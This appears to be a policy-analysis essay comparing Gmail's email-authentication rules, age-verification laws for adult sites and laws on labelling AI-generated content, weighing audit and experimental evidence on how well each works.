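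The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the machine that sends an email. A bank, for example, publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the sending machine is on it. A swindler can pass this check by putting their own domain in the return address and the bank's in the "From" line, which the recipient sees.

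With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a digital signature computed from the message and a secret key. The receiving server verifies it with a public key from the domain's directory entry. A valid signature means that someone with the domain's secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. But a swindler can sign with the key of their own domain.

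DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) blocks both tricks by requiring the domain in the "From" line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail: "reject", "quarantine" (usually the junk folder) or "none", which requests no action. The swindler can no longer send mail as if from the bank's domain, but mail from a lookalike domain the swindler owns would still pass.

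### What changed at Gmail

The FTC had preferred authentication to an "ADV:" label. In 2022 Gmail began to require some form of authentication from everyone who emails its users. Kumaran (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received had fallen by 75%.

Stricter rules for bulk senders followed in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Bulk senders must pass both SPF and DKIM, match the "From" domain to at least one of them, and publish a DMARC policy, which can be set to "none". According to *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*, by Hong Kong's computer emergency centre (HKCERT), Gmail at first returned temporary errors for a small portion of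 the mail that broke the rules, so that senders could fix the problem. It gradually began rejecting this mail in April 2024 and stepped up the rejections in November 2025.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's report that in 2024 Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail sells authentication services, and Google, the source of the figures, made the rules.

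The 75% and 65% falls measure different things, so they can't be combined into a single fall of 91%. Kumaran counts messages that users received, which a rule blocking unauthenticated mail would reduce even if no sender changed anything. The 2024 figure, in Valimail's wording, counts messages sent to Gmail users, which should fall only if senders authenticate their mail or stop sending it. If the wording is exact, the 2024 figure is better evidence that senders responded.

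Neither figure measures fraud. Suppose 65 of every 100 unauthenticated messages are newsletters from careless but lawful senders, and 35 are fraudulent. If all the lawful senders adopt authentication and none of the swindlers do, unauthenticated mail falls by 65% while the swindlers send as much as before. The provider still gains, because it can now send unauthenticated mail to spam without losing the newsletters.

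Kumaran similarly says that bulk senders with badly configured systems let attackers "hide in their midst". Kumaran also says that the first requirement helped Gmail block billions of malicious messages more precisely, but does not estimate how many would otherwise have reached an inbox. The scale of Gmail's filtering suggests some caution, because 265 billion messages a year is about 720 million a day, roughly 5% of the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages that Gmail was already blocking daily in 2023.

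Many of the senders who responded were probably careless rather than adversarial. Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or a DMARC policy in the first 60 days of 2024, as the deadline arrived. Most email marketers chose the policy "none", which let them meet Gmail's requirement without asking other providers to stop anyone from forging their domain.

Spammers had discovered email authentication much earlier. According to FMLink's *MX Logic reports 13 percent of spam messages use email authentication schemes* (2005), the filtering company found published records for SPF or a related scheme, Sender ID, behind 16% of spam in September 2004 and 13% of a sample of more than 1.2 million messages in January 2005. Nobody was forcing spammers to publish these records, so they can't have found it much of a burden. However, a published record does not mean that the message passed the check,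 and some of the spam may have forged respectable domains that had their own records. MX Logic also gave no figure for lawful mail, so we can't tell from its data whether authentication helped distinguish lawful senders from spammers at the time.

In Gmail's current rules, Google also tells bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.1% of their messages and never to let them reach 0.3%. Above that higher rate, more of their mail misses the inbox and Google refuses to help with delivery problems. The rules make it harder to escape a bad record, because Google counts all of a domain's subdomains together, never removes bulk-sender status, and gives new domains less time to comply. A spammer could still send 100,000 messages a day by splitting them across 21 domains, each under the 5,000-message daily limit, and face only the weaker requirement from 2022.

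Google's figures can't be used to isolate the effect of authentication on what reached people's inboxes. Google introduced the authentication requirement together with the complaint limit and a one-click unsubscribe rule, while Yahoo was introducing similar rules and Gmail's filters were changing. The accounts Google hosts for businesses and other organisations are a possible comparison group, since the rules do not cover them. If fraud had fallen faster in personal accounts, the rules would be a likely cause. But this comparison would understate their effect, because a company that sets up authentication for its domain usually does so for all its mail, including mail to these organisations.

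### American age-check laws

Since 1 January 2023, a Louisiana law has required websites on which more than a third of the material is adult to check visitors' ages against government identification or through a commercial service. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the Texas law by six votes to three.

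Pornhub introduced age checks in Louisiana and blocked all visitors, adults included, in nearly every other state that required them. XVideos and XNXX, the second and third most visited pornography sites, carried on as before. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, point out that the owner of XVideos and XNXX is in the Czech Republic, where an American state would have trouble enforcing a fine. Location alone doesn't explain the difference, because Pornhub's owner, Aylo, is also foreign, with its headquarters in Canada. Brown and colleagues suspect that Aylo complied because Pornhub was better known and had already been through a scandal over child abuse material.

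In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of age-verification laws on searches using Google Trends, which shows a search term's popularity in each state relative to its peak. They compared each state that had a law with a synthetic control, a combination of states without one, weighted so that their searches followed the same path before the law took effect. The estimated effect is any gap that opened afterward.

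Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose by 23.6%, and searches for the word "porn" rose by 4.3%. Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so combined searches for the two sites fell by about a quarter.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which limited their freedom to choose whichever analysis best supported them. However, they had already seen the results for Louisiana, and they later dropped some of the search terms and a planned test. They also re-ran the analysis with other start dates, methods and groups of states, producing 800 estimates for each search term. The effect was in the predicted direction in at least 98% of the estimates for Pornhub, XVideos and "porn", and in 81% for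 VPNs. All the exceptions came from analyses that used the date the legislature passed the law rather than the date it took effect.

Google assigns a search to a state by the user's internet address, so a person in Texas who uses a VPN can seem to have stopped searching in Texas. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem with data from Comscore, a company that pays people to install tracking software. Their panel covered about 550,000 American adults from 2022 to 2024, and each device was counted in its home state wherever its connection appeared to come from. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had just shut down with devices in states where it had not, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to eight weeks after.

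Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the fall in searches. Time on all adult sites together fell by only 8%. Brown and colleagues worked out what had happened to every 100 hours that people used to spend on the 25 largest sites.

| What happened to the time | Hours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Stayed at sites that had never complied | 50 |
| Stayed at complying sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 10 |
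| Was no longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

People spent 60 of the remaining 90 hours on sites that ignored the law. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on sites that should have been closed to them. They found no sign that people moved to obscure sites outside the top 25, which somewhat eases the concern that the laws would push people towards the worst sites.

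Because both studies compare states with and without a law over the same weeks, a national change such as a new search algorithm is unlikely to explain the results. But the comparison states were also affected to some degree. Georgia Tech researchers later found age-check services in use on more than 500 websites visited from New York, which had no such mandate. The Comscore panel also consists mostly of desktop computers, so the exact split of hours may not hold for phones, and it does not record private browsing.

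Both studies also combine the effect of checking ages with the effect of Pornhub's decision to block everyone. In Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open to adults who proved their age, searches for it fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale. The average fall was 34 points across all the states with age-check laws that Lang and colleagues studied. An age check seems to have deterred people about as much as a full block, though one state is weak evidence.

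The biggest gap concerns children, whom the laws are meant to protect. Google Trends does not record age, and Comscore does not track minors. Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also find ways around the laws. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without them.

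### The British law and sites abroad

British law has required "highly effective" age checks on sites where users upload pornography since 25 July 2025. Within a week, Ofcom, the communications regulator, had opened investigations into four companies that together ran 34 sites (Ofcom, 2025).

Compliance among popular sites rose quickly. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 41 of the 100 most popular pornographic sites had age checks in August 2025 and 64 had them in June 2026. Ten more blocked British visitors, and 26 still showed pornography to anyone. All of the top ten had checks. BBC News' *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* reports Ofcom's estimate that sites with checks received more than three quarters of daily traffic to the top 100.

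These figures overstate compliance with the law, because small sites comply much less. When Ofcom grouped about 200 sites by how many visitors they had before the law, around 90% of the busier sites had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the quieter ones. The number of top-100 sites with checks has also been falling since January 2026. Ofcom attributes this to sites without checks gaining enough visitors to enter the list.

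Ofcom followed traffic to 58 sites and found that visits to those with checks fell sharply. Of the 17 sites that never added checks, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. But average traffic to the unchecked sites stayed roughly level, so most of the missing visitors did not move to them. Those visitors may have used VPNs, gone to sites outside the sample or watched less. Ofcom had no comparison country, so its numbers are weaker evidence of cause than the American ones.

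Ofcom has data on children, which the American studies lack. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it tracked the devices of a panel aged 8 to 14, and 8% of them visited a pornographic site in a given month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, so many probably ended at the check. Five children had visited such sites both before and after the law, and their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. But four of the five visited more sites than before, apparently looking for one that would let them in. Five children are far too few to measure either change reliably.

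In a separate survey, 5% of children said they had used a VPN within six months to reach material or features meant for older people. Ofcom concludes that circumvention appears low but warns that children may not admit to it. Even if the 5% figure is accurate, it is not obviously low, because only 8% of the younger panel visited any pornographic site in a month.

By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites had then added checks or blocked the UK. It had fined seven providers a total of £4.38 million. In September Ofcom (2026) announced a further £730,000 penalty against a provider whose site had by then introduced checks. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) describes several sites dedicated to material harmful to children that blocked the UK or added checks without a formal case, after Ofcom staff contacted them.

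This record suggests that a national regulator can influence at least some companies beyond its borders. At least two of the companies Ofcom fined, an LLC and an S.A., have legal forms that do not exist in British company law. But the 73% covers every site under investigation, wherever its owner is based, so it is not a compliance rate for foreign sites. It also does not show how many sites would have added checks without an investigation. The owners of the sites Ofcom has not yet reached may also be the hardest to persuade.

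A site with an age check may still let children through. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested checks on adult sites in several European countries and found none that reliably withstood a realistic attempt to get around it. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Pornhub was meeting its duty to keep children away from pornography, even though Pornhub's owner, Aylo, had complied earlier than many of its rivals.

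### Who controls the way in

Google controls what reaches Gmail inboxes, so a bulk sender who refuses to authenticate loses that audience. An adult site that ignores an age-check law keeps its audience and may gain some of the visitors its competitors turn away. A site that obeys the law loses more visitors as more of its competitors ignore it.

Ofcom's seven fines up to July 2026 average about £626,000 per provider. A site that would lose £1 million a year in advertising by adding age checks would be better off ignoring the law, even if it were certain to pay an average fine every year. Ofcom has tried to remove this advantage by pursuing sites that grow after failing to add checks, so a site that profits from its competitors' compliance is more likely to be investigated next. Neowin's *Ofcom investigates more porn sites for age check failures* describes a group of 22 such sites that together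 have more than 8 million British visitors a month. Digital Watch's *Ofcom investigates adult platforms under Online Safety Act age-check rules* shows that Ofcom was still using this criterion in May 2026.

Gmail also has an easier job because hardly any of its users want a message from a fake bank, whereas many visitors to adult sites will look for a way past an age check. If Gmail's users had wanted the mail it was blocking, some of them would have opened accounts elsewhere. We therefore can't tell from these two cases how much of the difference comes from the gatekeeper's position and how much from what users want.

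The evidence on Gmail looks stronger partly because it covers only what happens where the rule is enforced. The equivalent measure for the American laws, visits to Pornhub, fell by 54%, but the Comscore data put the fall across all adult sites at 8%. Kumaran and Valimail give no such overall figure for the fraud that reached people, by email or otherwise.

Legislators could look for a gatekeeper that both compliant and non-compliant sites depend on. Brown and colleagues consider age checks on the user's device, which would work even over a VPN, but a site that ignores the law could also ignore the device's signal.

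Search engines can penalise such a site more easily, because they don't need the owner's cooperation to make it harder to find. In Ofcom's panel, 62% of the children who visited pornographic sites had gone there straight from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom tested general searches for pornography on Google in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. Google and Bing already apply stricter settings to users they infer to be children, and have agreed to work with Ofcom to make unprotected sites harder to find.

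## Audits of AI-output labels: who marks generated text, images and video

The person who uploads an AI-generated picture to social media can tick a box to label it, the platform can add a label after examining the file, or the program that generated the picture can build in a mark. Spam laws had to rely on the sender to label messages. The company behind a popular image generator is much easier to find than a spammer, gains little from any one user's deception, and can mark every picture without relying on users to remember. Lawmakers have therefore placed much of the duty on the makers of these tools, but they differ on what uploaders and platforms must do.

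### Who must declare under each law

The EU's AI Act divides labelling duties between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Under Article 50, providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. According to the European Commission, deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty to disclose text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

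People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not count as deployers, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidelines. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Drowning in AI Slop* that this could exempt a large share of the people who post AI content on social media. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do this but does not require them.

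Both duties have applied since August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers four extra months, until 2 December, to mark the output of older systems. Providers that break the rule now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The most recent audits date from August and September, too early to measure the full effect.

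The law does not specify how to mark AI output. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary method for companies to show that they comply. Under the code, most files need both a signed provenance record and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot hold a provenance record, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Companies that sign the code must also offer a detector for their marks, free in most cases.

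By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney and Runway, which all offer image generators, are not on the list. They must still obey the law and persuade regulators that their own methods are good enough.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers of AI tools must put a visible label on content that could mislead the public, and hidden information about its origin in the file. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must then check each file. If they find the hidden information, they label the post as AI-generated. If they find only a user's declaration, they label it as possibly AI-generated. Even if they find neither, they label it as suspected AI content if they detect other signs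 of generation. A provider may leave out the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

India's February 2026 amendment to its internet rules requires platforms with at least five million registered users in the country to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label synthetic content. A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. This gives platforms a reason to doubt uploaders' declarations, whereas ICRA and the state spam laws gave no one a reason to doubt self-declarations.

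California's AI Transparency Act places obligations on AI companies and large platforms, but none on uploaders. Since 2 August 2026, companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users have had to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detector. The law does not cover text. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check for standard provenance data and show users what they find. They may not knowingly remove that data.

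| Law | Generating tool | Uploader | Platform | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Machine-readable marks | Professional users disclose deepfakes and some text | Labels suggested, not required | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems |
| China | Visible label and hidden information | Declares | Checks files and adds a label | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Label and, where feasible, hidden information | Declares on large platforms | Large platforms verify and label | 20 February 2026 |
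| California | Hidden disclosure, optional visible label, detector | No duty | Large platforms read and show provenance data | 2 August 2026; 1 January 2027 for platforms |

### How a watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) shows how a program can mark text without adding anything a reader would notice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score. Before each choice, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The model can still choose a red token when no green one fits, but over a long passage it chooses more green tokens than would be expected by chance.

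Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. A count of 130 is 30 above the expected number, which gives a z-score of about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance.

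Short passages are much harder to judge. If 13 of 20 tokens are green, the proportion is the same 65%, but about one in eight unmarked passages would have at least that many by chance. The EU code exempts very short text and accepts that watermarks in free-form text may be less reliable than those in very long text. Even with a strict threshold, a z-score of 4.2, a platform that checked ten million posts written by people would wrongly flag more than a hundred.

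*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID watermark for text. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament among them, using secret random scores to pick each winner. The detector looks for text whose tokens score unusually well. In a test covering nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

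SynthID also marks images, audio and video, with changes too small for people to notice. Google is no longer its only user. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. When Rijsbosch and colleagues generated pictures and videos with ten popular tools in September 2026, they found SynthID in files from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway. Nine of the ten tools put some information about AI in the metadata, and six of those attached a signed provenance record. The tenth, Luma, added only a visible watermark.

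Someone determined enough can remove or damage any of these marks, so a missing mark does not prove that a person made the content.

### Why provenance records disappear

Most signed provenance records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe helped to found. The generator writes a short statement with details such as the tool's name and the time, then computes a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture. It signs the statement and the hash with a secret key and attaches them to the file, along with a certificate that identifies the key's owner. A program that opens the file can recompute the hash and check the signature.

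The record is stored as metadata in the same file as the picture. Platforms usually make resized copies of each upload for phones and computers, and they may leave all the metadata out of those copies. Removing metadata can also protect privacy, because a phone can record where its owner took a photograph. To keep the information, a platform would have to read the record before processing the file and then sign a new one for each copy, because a resized picture no longer matches the hash in the old record.

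Few platforms preserve provenance records in the files that users download. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts and found that most of the original provenance signals were gone, although the marks that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect generally survived. Only TikTok consistently attached new signals to match the labels it had applied. Anyone who downloads a labelled picture from another platform and posts it elsewhere may therefore remove its record without meaning to hide anything. The EU code encourages platforms to preserve these records but does not require it.

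### Models that need not mark at all

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether its output carries a mark, and the EU code has become less demanding on this point. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft suggested building marks into the weights of such models during training. The final version only encourages model makers to implement watermarking at the model level, and it lets open-source providers meet one of its rules by advising users in the documentation not to tamper with metadata. Article 50 itself imposes a duty on providers of AI systems and does not explicitly cover general-purpose models.

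An uploader who chooses an open-weight model gives up little quality. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A propagandist who refuses to use a watermarked service can therefore generate text about as good as the best such service produced three months earlier. Raschka compared general language models, so the gap could be larger or smaller for image and video generators.

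Even if the large companies marked all their AI output, unmarked AI content would still circulate alongside photographs and articles made by people. Readers can therefore infer as little from a missing "AI-generated" label as they could from a missing "ADV:".

### How often generators and platforms add the label

In early 2025, marking was still unusual outside the largest companies. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), an audit of 50 AI image systems, found machine-readable marks in the output of 19, or 38%. Only eight used an invisible watermark, and nine showed a visible disclosure. Nearly all the companies that built a model and offered it to the public marked their output in some way, while services built on someone else's model mostly did not. The 38% is a share of systems, so the share of pictures with a mark would be much larger if the few companies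 that marked their output also made most of the pictures.

Once a generator has marked its output, platforms have to read the mark. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

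In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted 17 files from ten tools to four platforms, though YouTube received only the eight videos. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
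| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The rise at Instagram is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from the choice of tools. In March, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach C2PA records to files from its own generator. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta used a different metadata field. Instagram recognised some of those pictures. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them, but LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every file from OpenAI. The device Indicator used to upload a file also affected whether it got a label.

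Platforms could have avoided some of the September failures by reading the file. Luma adds no machine-readable signal, but the other 52 uploads carried one, and the platforms labelled 34 of these (65%). TikTok reads C2PA records but did not label either of the OpenAI files, which both had them. YouTube and Instagram each labelled one Luma file, so they must have used something other than standard metadata.

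A label can also be hard to see. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40% of AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

### What happens to real posts

Test uploads are unusually easy cases for platforms because the researchers leave the marks intact. To study other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They searched for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five connected with AI. Three of the researchers then examined 500 randomly chosen posts by eye, usually with two people checking each post, and discussed every disagreement.

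The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, using a broad definition based on the Commission's guidelines that covers any realistic fake of something that exists or plausibly could. Searches for the risk words had turned up 43 of these, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, chance alone makes the result consistent with a true rate of about 21% to 47%. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and included fabricated war footage and many depictions of politicians.

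If the platforms had labelled these 43 as reliably as they labelled the test uploads, about 26 would have had a label instead of 14. Uploaders who removed marks, or who used tools that never added any, could account for the difference. But the comparison can't show how many uploaders did this, because some of the posts were up to three years old, made when fewer tools marked their output and fewer platforms looked for marks.

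AI labels increasingly come from platforms rather than uploaders. AI Forensics, a European research group, found in 2025 that around half of the AI content in TikTok's search results was labelled. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but the audit found only 13 AI posts there. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, uploaders had added most of the labels in that audit. A later AI Forensics study of TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content found uploader labels on 30% of their posts and labels from TikTok itself on about 1%. A year later, uploaders had added only about 40% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok and Instagram. Automatic labelling is more promising than uploader labelling because it does not depend on the uploader's honesty, although it works only if the uploader has not removed or altered the mark it detects.

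### Carelessness and concealment

When Google fails to label a video from its own generator, it is probably not trying to hide the video's origin, because it has publicly promised to label such videos and has little to gain from missing one. Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics at Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Fines, deadlines and embarrassing audits should reduce this kind of failure. Scores have risen since autumn 2025, which suggests that such failures can be reduced, but none of the audits can separate the effect of the new laws from that of publicity or ordinary engineering.

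It is harder to tell why uploaders leave posts unlabelled. Posts found by searching for AI words had labels much more often than those found by searching for risk words. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that people who write "madewithai" in a caption may also be more willing to tick the box, may be less likely to strip out marks, or may alert the platform's software with the caption. Someone who posts a fake picture of a flood without a label could be a propagandist, or could have copied it from a friend and believed it.

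Platforms give uploaders little reason to declare AI use. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that most platforms respond to undisclosed AI content by adding the label themselves, and only a few do anything more. An uploader who conceals AI use therefore usually risks nothing worse than the label an honest uploader gets immediately. Suppose a label reduces a post's audience by 20% and the platform catches 60% of undeclared posts. Declaring loses 20% of the audience, while concealing loses 12% on average. To make declaring the better choice, the platform would have to cut the audience of the posts it catches by at least another 14 percentage points. Better detection would narrow the difference but couldn't reverse it without a penalty.

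YouTube lets creators remove AI labels applied by the detection system it introduced in May 2026, but not labels based on firmer signals such as provenance records. This protects people whose real footage was mislabeled, but it also lets people who want to deceive viewers remove accurate labels.

### AI text in newspapers and journals

Newspapers and scientific journals make an interesting comparison because their writers sign their work. Anyone who breaks a disclosure rule is easy to find.

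*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) tested about 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers with Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram classified about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that five disclosed the use of AI. Not every newspaper requires disclosure, so the other 95 are not all violations. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram.

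The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors who submit papers to its journals to say whether they used AI. It checked submissions with Pangram, an AI-text detector, and *Nature* reported the results in *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* (2025). In 2024, 23% of submitted abstracts contained text that was probably AI-generated, but fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed it. After the association banned reviewers from using AI text generators in late 2023, the share of reviews with apparent AI text halved, then more than doubled by early 2024.

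*Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. He and Bu searched the full text of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed any use of AI. The use of AI rose just as fast at journals with a policy as at those without one. This is weaker evidence of failure than the title suggests, because a duty to disclose AI use need not reduce it. The small number of disclosures is stronger evidence that the rule is failing.

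Few of these authors are adversarial in the way a phishing gang is. Many probably used a chatbot to correct their English and did not think it counted, or worried that an editor would think less of the paper. They gain a little by staying silent. Spammers escaped the labelling laws because investigators could not find them. These authors are easy to find, since their names and universities are printed on the paper, but that evidently makes little difference when hardly any journal checks.

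### A precedent in political advertising

Facebook ran a much larger system of self-declaration before AI labels existed. It required advertisers to declare political advertisements, which then carried a notice of who had paid for them, and it also looked for undeclared ones itself. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million advertisements from mid-2020 to early 2021, of which 4.2 million were political.

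Advertisers declared most of the political advertisements. The audit focused on about 189,000 undeclared advertisements that Facebook had flagged or should have flagged. Facebook correctly flagged about 32,000 as political, missed about 117,000, and wrongly flagged about 40,000. It therefore caught roughly a fifth of the undeclared political advertisements, and more than half of the advertisements it flagged were not political. In some countries, it missed clearly political advertisers up to 53 times as often as in the United States.

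A genuine campaign lost little by declaring its advertisements as political, because it wanted voters to know who it was. But when Facebook temporarily banned political advertising in the United States around the 2020 election, an advertisement honestly declared as political would not run. Some advertisers kept running political advertisements without declaring them, and Facebook failed to stop them.

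The study could cover only advertisers that had run at least one advertisement marked as political, by themselves or by Facebook. This left out any front group that never declared an advertisement and was never caught. The true number of missed advertisements must therefore be higher than the study's count, and the uncounted ones probably include the most deliberate evasion.

### Content that no audit finds

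Audits of AI labels can also miss undeclared fakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted a post as generated only if they could see clear signs, so the most convincing fakes may have passed as real. If they missed another 29 unlabelled deepfakes, as many as they found, the labelling rate in the risk-word searches would be 14 of 72, or 19%, instead of 33%. Five posts that the researchers could not confirm as AI-generated had a platform label. Outsiders cannot tell whether the platforms had better information or were wrong.

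Text audits depend on software that misses some AI writing and wrongly flags some human writing. For example, a detector might catch 90% of AI-generated articles and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. In a sample of 10,000 articles, 900 of them AI-generated, it would flag 810 AI articles and 91 human ones. The total of 901 is almost exactly the true number of AI articles, but about one flag in ten is wrong. If only 100 of the articles were AI-generated, it would flag 90 of them and 99 human ones, so most of the flags would be wrong. An audit can therefore estimate the overall rate well with a detector that makes too many errors to justify punishing individual writers.

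Bontcheva and colleagues judged that detectors that work without a mark were not yet mature enough to meet the quality standards in EU law. Companies' detectors for their own marks have problems too. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled all but one. For now, someone checking a picture may have to try each company's detector in turn. Companies that have signed the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

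## Experiments on how people read labels and their absence

The most recent audit found platform labels on only a third of the deepfakes that appeared in searches on risky subjects. People who see AI labels therefore also see a lot of unlabeled AI content. Whether the labels help them depends partly on what they conclude when a label is missing.

### Items without a label

After the 2016 American election, Facebook began attaching the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to some false news stories. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested how this affected the way people read stories without the tag. The researchers showed 24 political headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group saw the tag on six of the 12 false headlines, and a control group saw no tags.

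On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without the tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Pennycook and colleagues call this rise the implied truth effect. Both the rise and the effect of the tag itself were tiny. When the researchers asked some of the people who had seen tags what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

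A second experiment put a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. The 1,568 participants, who all said they were willing to share political content, decided which headlines they would consider sharing. The rate was 16.1% for stamped headlines and 36.2% for unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% for false headlines in the control group.

In a third group, three quarters of the true headlines also carried a "TRUE" stamp. The implied truth effect reversed slightly, with the odds of sharing an unstamped headline about 20% lower than in the control group.

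Arithmetic explains both results. Imagine 100 headlines, half of them true, and fact-checkers who examine half of each kind without error and mark only the false ones. They mark 25, which leaves 50 true and 25 false headlines unmarked. A reader who knows this should put the chance that an unmarked headline is true at 67%, up from 50%. If the checkers also mark the true headlines they examine, 25 true and 25 false ones remain unmarked, and the chance is 50% again. Pennycook and colleagues' model allows for checkers' mistakes and leads to the same conclusion. The "TRUE" stamp works like a credential, because it removes harmless items from the undeclared pool.

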